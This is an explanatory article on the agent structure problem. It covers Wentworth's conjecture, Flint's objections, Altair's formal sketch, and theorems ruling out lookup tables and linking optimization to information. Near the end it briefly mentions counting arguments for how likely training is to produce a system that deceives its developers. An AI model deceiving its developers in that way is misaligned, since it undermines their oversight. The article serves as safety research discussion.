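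The routine serves the wasp's offspring well, but the wasp doesn't seem to have worked it out. The reader asked whether the wasp might be part of a larger agent that used the places where the wasp's ancestors lived as the "world model" for its search. That agent would be evolution, and its goal would be survival, whatever the wasp appears to want.

The reader thought that definitions this loose make the conjecture practically guaranteed, because nothing can reliably bring about a specific outcome without information about that outcome. Garrabrant did want his definition to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone can't get much beyond the wasp's kind of behaviour unless it produces a creature that does its own optimising.

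Including evolution makes the conjecture much less informative about the wasp. The conjecture then implies that something once searched for a good routine, but not that the wasp could find a new one when somebody moves the cricket.

### Steering distant parts of the world

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) wants to show that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably has a world model and a search process inside it. This probability should approach 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder.

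Wentworth added the word "robustly" to the problem statement after a comment by Thane Ruthenis. An ordinary thermostat can keep a room warm in ordinary weather, but Ruthenis imagined one that could do so while a hostile civilisation tried to cool the room. It would have to predict its opponents' actions and work out how to counter unfamiliar attacks, so one might expect it to need a model and a search.

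Wentworth defines search and the world model by how they connect to the rest of the system. He uses the broadest reading of search, which doesn't require the system to construct candidates. The goal going in and the plan coming out form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all information between the inside and the outside. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth says the form of these queries is a wide-open question.

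He would give no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. In his view, the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem prove only this. The setting also has to allow for hidden states, which the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues does not.

A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because a proof can use any setting that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a disproof has to rule out all such settings. Wentworth expected people to appeal to Rice's theorem for a disproof. The theorem states that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Wentworth replies that real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

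In the comments, Alex Flint questioned whether modelling and planning have to be separate. Suppose a robot must choose where to stand to catch a parcel, so as to minimise the average squared distance to the landing point. It starts anywhere, then repeatedly guesses several landing points, checks how well each fits the evidence, shifts its position slightly towards each in proportion to the fit, and discards the guesses. If the evidence makes a landing at 2 metres three times as likely as one at 6 metres, the robot settles at about 3 metres. A robot that first worked out the probabilities, 75% and 25%, and then planned would stand in the same place. But Flint's robot never stores those probabilities, so someone who searched its memory would not find a model of what it believes.

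Flint grants that this method generally needs more computation. He thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. His construction shows that a successful agent need not have separate parts, but most might still have them if whatever produces agents favours efficiency. An agent's parts can also overlap in practice, as in the Sokoban network, where the same numbers serve as both a plan and its score.

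Flint also listed systems that seem to steer distant things without a model or a search. One is a pathogen that is released into a large population and makes people cough. Another is a script that waits 24 hours and then exploits an operating system flaw to take over computers across the internet. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust, since immune systems adapt and somebody eventually patches the flaw.

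Eigil Rischel answered the second example differently. He argued that a computer is extremely unlikely to contain such a script by chance, so the programmer, who has a world model, must count as part of the system. Flint objected that a lump of atoms is even less likely to form a programmer by chance. Rischel's answer also brings back the causal history that Wentworth's version left out.

Jermyn found natural selection the most confusing case, and Flint offered an artificial version of it. A computer builds simple robots, records each day which of them collected the most of some resource, and builds more like those. If this process has a model and a plan, they are spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. Suppose the computer also trains a predictor of how well each kind of robot will perform, and searches for kinds with high predicted scores. It then clearly has a model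 and a search, but they were added to speed up a process that already worked without them. Flint suspects that using a distinct model and search is only one way to turn information into action, and that natural processes may not work this way.

### A formal sketch

In 2024, Altair, working with a team at the training programme AI Safety Camp, set out what a theorem would have to contain. At each time step, a program receives an observation, updates its memory and produces an action, which changes the environment. Altair calls the programs policies, but he needs to distinguish two that behave alike and work differently. The sketch has five ingredients:

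- a class of environments in which to run every program
- a class of programs, which includes lookup tables, ideal agents and whatever lies between
- a measure of performance across all the environments after *t* steps, with δ for the gap between a program's performance and the ideal
- a limit, *n*, on the length of a program's description
- a degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

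Discard every program that is too long or performs too badly. The theorem would state that each program left has

agent structure ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*).

If ε were 0.1 for some choice of the three numbers, every surviving program would have a score of at least 0.9. The statement is trivially true if ε is always 1. Altair hopes that ε approaches zero as the test gets longer and the gap in performance closes, but he accepts that some programs might perform perfectly forever with no agent structure.

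Good performance can suggest agent-like structure only if the class of environments is varied. Altair warns against a class that contains only mazes without loops, with performance measured by whether the program ever reaches the end. A program that follows the left-hand wall solves every such maze, because the walls lead it through all the corridors in turn. It succeeds in infinitely many environments without using a map or comparing routes. In a maze with loops, it could circle a detached block of wall forever.

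The length limit is meant to rule out lookup tables. If each observation is a single bit, there are 2*ᵗ* possible histories of length *t*, and a table needs a row for each. The storage figures below allow one bit per row for the action and nothing for the history.

| Length of history | Rows | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 131 kilobytes |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 134 megabytes |
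| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 137 gigabytes |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ bytes |

By contrast, a program that outputs 1 whenever it has seen an odd number of 1s needs one bit of memory and the same few lines of code at every length. For any fixed *n*, a long enough test therefore excludes every complete table. But *n* must be large enough to include the agents.

A limit on length doesn't exclude simple rules. The wall-follower is far shorter than a planner, so any limit that admits planners also admits it. Only harder and more varied environments can exclude it. Altair notes that a finite table may have no row for what happens in a larger class of environments, so these environments might also exclude tables, even with no limit on length.

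Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he has specified what kind of mathematical object each ingredient is but hasn't defined most of them. The most serious gap is the degree of structure, which is still undefined. His team asked what it would mean mathematically for part of a program to be a planning module or a model of something else, and the question remains open. *Agent*, another Dovetail page, lists five parts an agent should have: a boundary, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism that chooses actions using the model and the values. It allows the model and the planning to be mixed together, as in Flint's construction, and suggests measuring how far a system is from an ideal agent, though that distance hasn't been defined.

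### Partial results

Researchers at Dovetail have proved theorems about properties weaker than agent structure. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) turns the argument about length into a bound. Suppose we test a program on many inputs, and all its answers are correct. If the program were a table, it would have to store every input and output, though it could use short codes for them. If the table has *M* cells and entry *i* appears in *mᵢ* of them, the codes take up at least

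Σ *mᵢ* log₂(*M* / *mᵢ*)

bits. With 100 different inputs and 100 different outputs, there are 200 distinct entries, which need 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,529 bits. A program of 1,000 bits that gets all 100 right can't be a table. If half the outputs were "yes" and half "no", the bound would be only 964 bits and the test would prove nothing, so a tester should choose inputs with varied outputs.

The post calls this a "very weak" result of the desired kind. The result requires knowing the program's length, and it doesn't rule out a program that does some calculation and then consults a small table. Commenters pointed out that most real programs mix calculation and table lookup.

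Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026) reaches a more specific conclusion. Cross assumes that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the goal and the history one symbol at a time, and the state it ends in determines the action. A table in this setting has finitely many entries and one default action for every other input. Cross calls a policy more robust if its total success grows faster as environments and goals are added.

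Suppose a robot follows a table that covers every combination of starting square and charger position on a five-by-five floor, and moves up in any case the table doesn't cover. On a separate ten-by-ten floor, moving up reaches the charger from 450 of the 9,900 possible arrangements. On a 100-by-100 floor, it works in about 0.5% of them. As the floors get larger, the robot's successes increase no faster than those of a robot that always moves up.

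A policy that is more robust than every robot with one fixed action therefore can't be a table. It must choose at least two actions for infinitely many inputs each. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by returning to states it has already visited, so it must contain at least two different cycles.

The feedback robot shows how little this requires. It can tell whether the charger is to its left or right by comparing the two column numbers digit by digit, starting with the most significant digit. The first difference gives the answer, and the robot then stays in a "left" or "right" state however many digits follow. These two states are the two cycles. The robot reaches the charger on empty floors of any size without a map or a search. Cross says the result is a long way from what one would need to call a policy an agent.

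Another theorem, which Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004, concerns information about the environment. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) presents it as a step towards the agent structure problem. Let *X* be the state of the environment before an action *A*. Then

Δ*H* ≤ Δ*H*_blind + *I*(*X*; *A*),

where Δ*H* is how much the entropy of the environment falls, Δ*H*_blind is the largest fall that any policy could achieve without information about *X*, and *I*(*X*; *A*) is the information that the action carries about *X*.

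For example, suppose the wind turns a dial to one of eight equally likely positions, which gives it 3 bits of entropy. A robot then turns the dial by some amount. If the robot can't see the dial, all eight positions stay equally likely no matter how far the robot turns it. If the dial always ends at zero, the robot's action must carry 3 bits of information about where the wind left the dial. But if the robot can press a button that resets the dial to zero, it doesn't need to see the dial, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot has any information about the dial's position.

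An extension from Dovetail's 2026 fellowship measures how close the outcome comes to a goal instead of how predictable it is. Suppose someone's goal is to go out, taking an umbrella only if it is raining. They could make the outcome perfectly predictable by always staying at home, so the original theorem implies nothing about a person who goes out properly equipped 99% of the time. The extension shows that this person must have information about the weather.

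*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) studies how much information an optimal policy must contain about its world, but explicitly makes no claim about the form this information takes. Such information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient, since a thermostat also has information about its room. Nayebi expects capable systems with different architectures to develop similar internal organisation, including persistent memory and specialised modules, but also finds that different tests select for different structure. The theorem Altair wants might therefore support a different definition of an agent for each class of environments.

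### Why the answer matters

Proponents want to draw conclusions about structure because they expect a system's structure to carry over to new situations, while its observed behaviour may not. In the discussion of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, its author compared two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by computing the best response and the other by looking it up. Systems like language models can receive far more inputs than they could store answers for, so the two would have to respond differently to some inputs. A critic replied that knowing a system isn't a lookup table is rarely as useful as knowing which algorithm it runs.

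Dovetail argues that if the conjecture is mostly true, good performance alone would put a lower limit on how agent-like a system is. Developers already measure performance when they train AI systems, so they could calculate this limit without examining the systems' internals. Altair also hopes to improve on informal "counting arguments", which are used to estimate how likely training is to produce a system that deceives its developers, based on how many deceptive and non-deceptive systems would perform well.

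If the conjecture is false, some systems can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being structured like agents. Dovetail regards such systems as less dangerous, and Altair says that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

Even a full proof would leave open which goals a system has and whether it is safe. A high degree of agent structure would suggest only that the system will pursue its goals competently in unfamiliar situations. A system with little agent structure could still be dangerous, since Flint's pathogen can do great harm without a model or a search.
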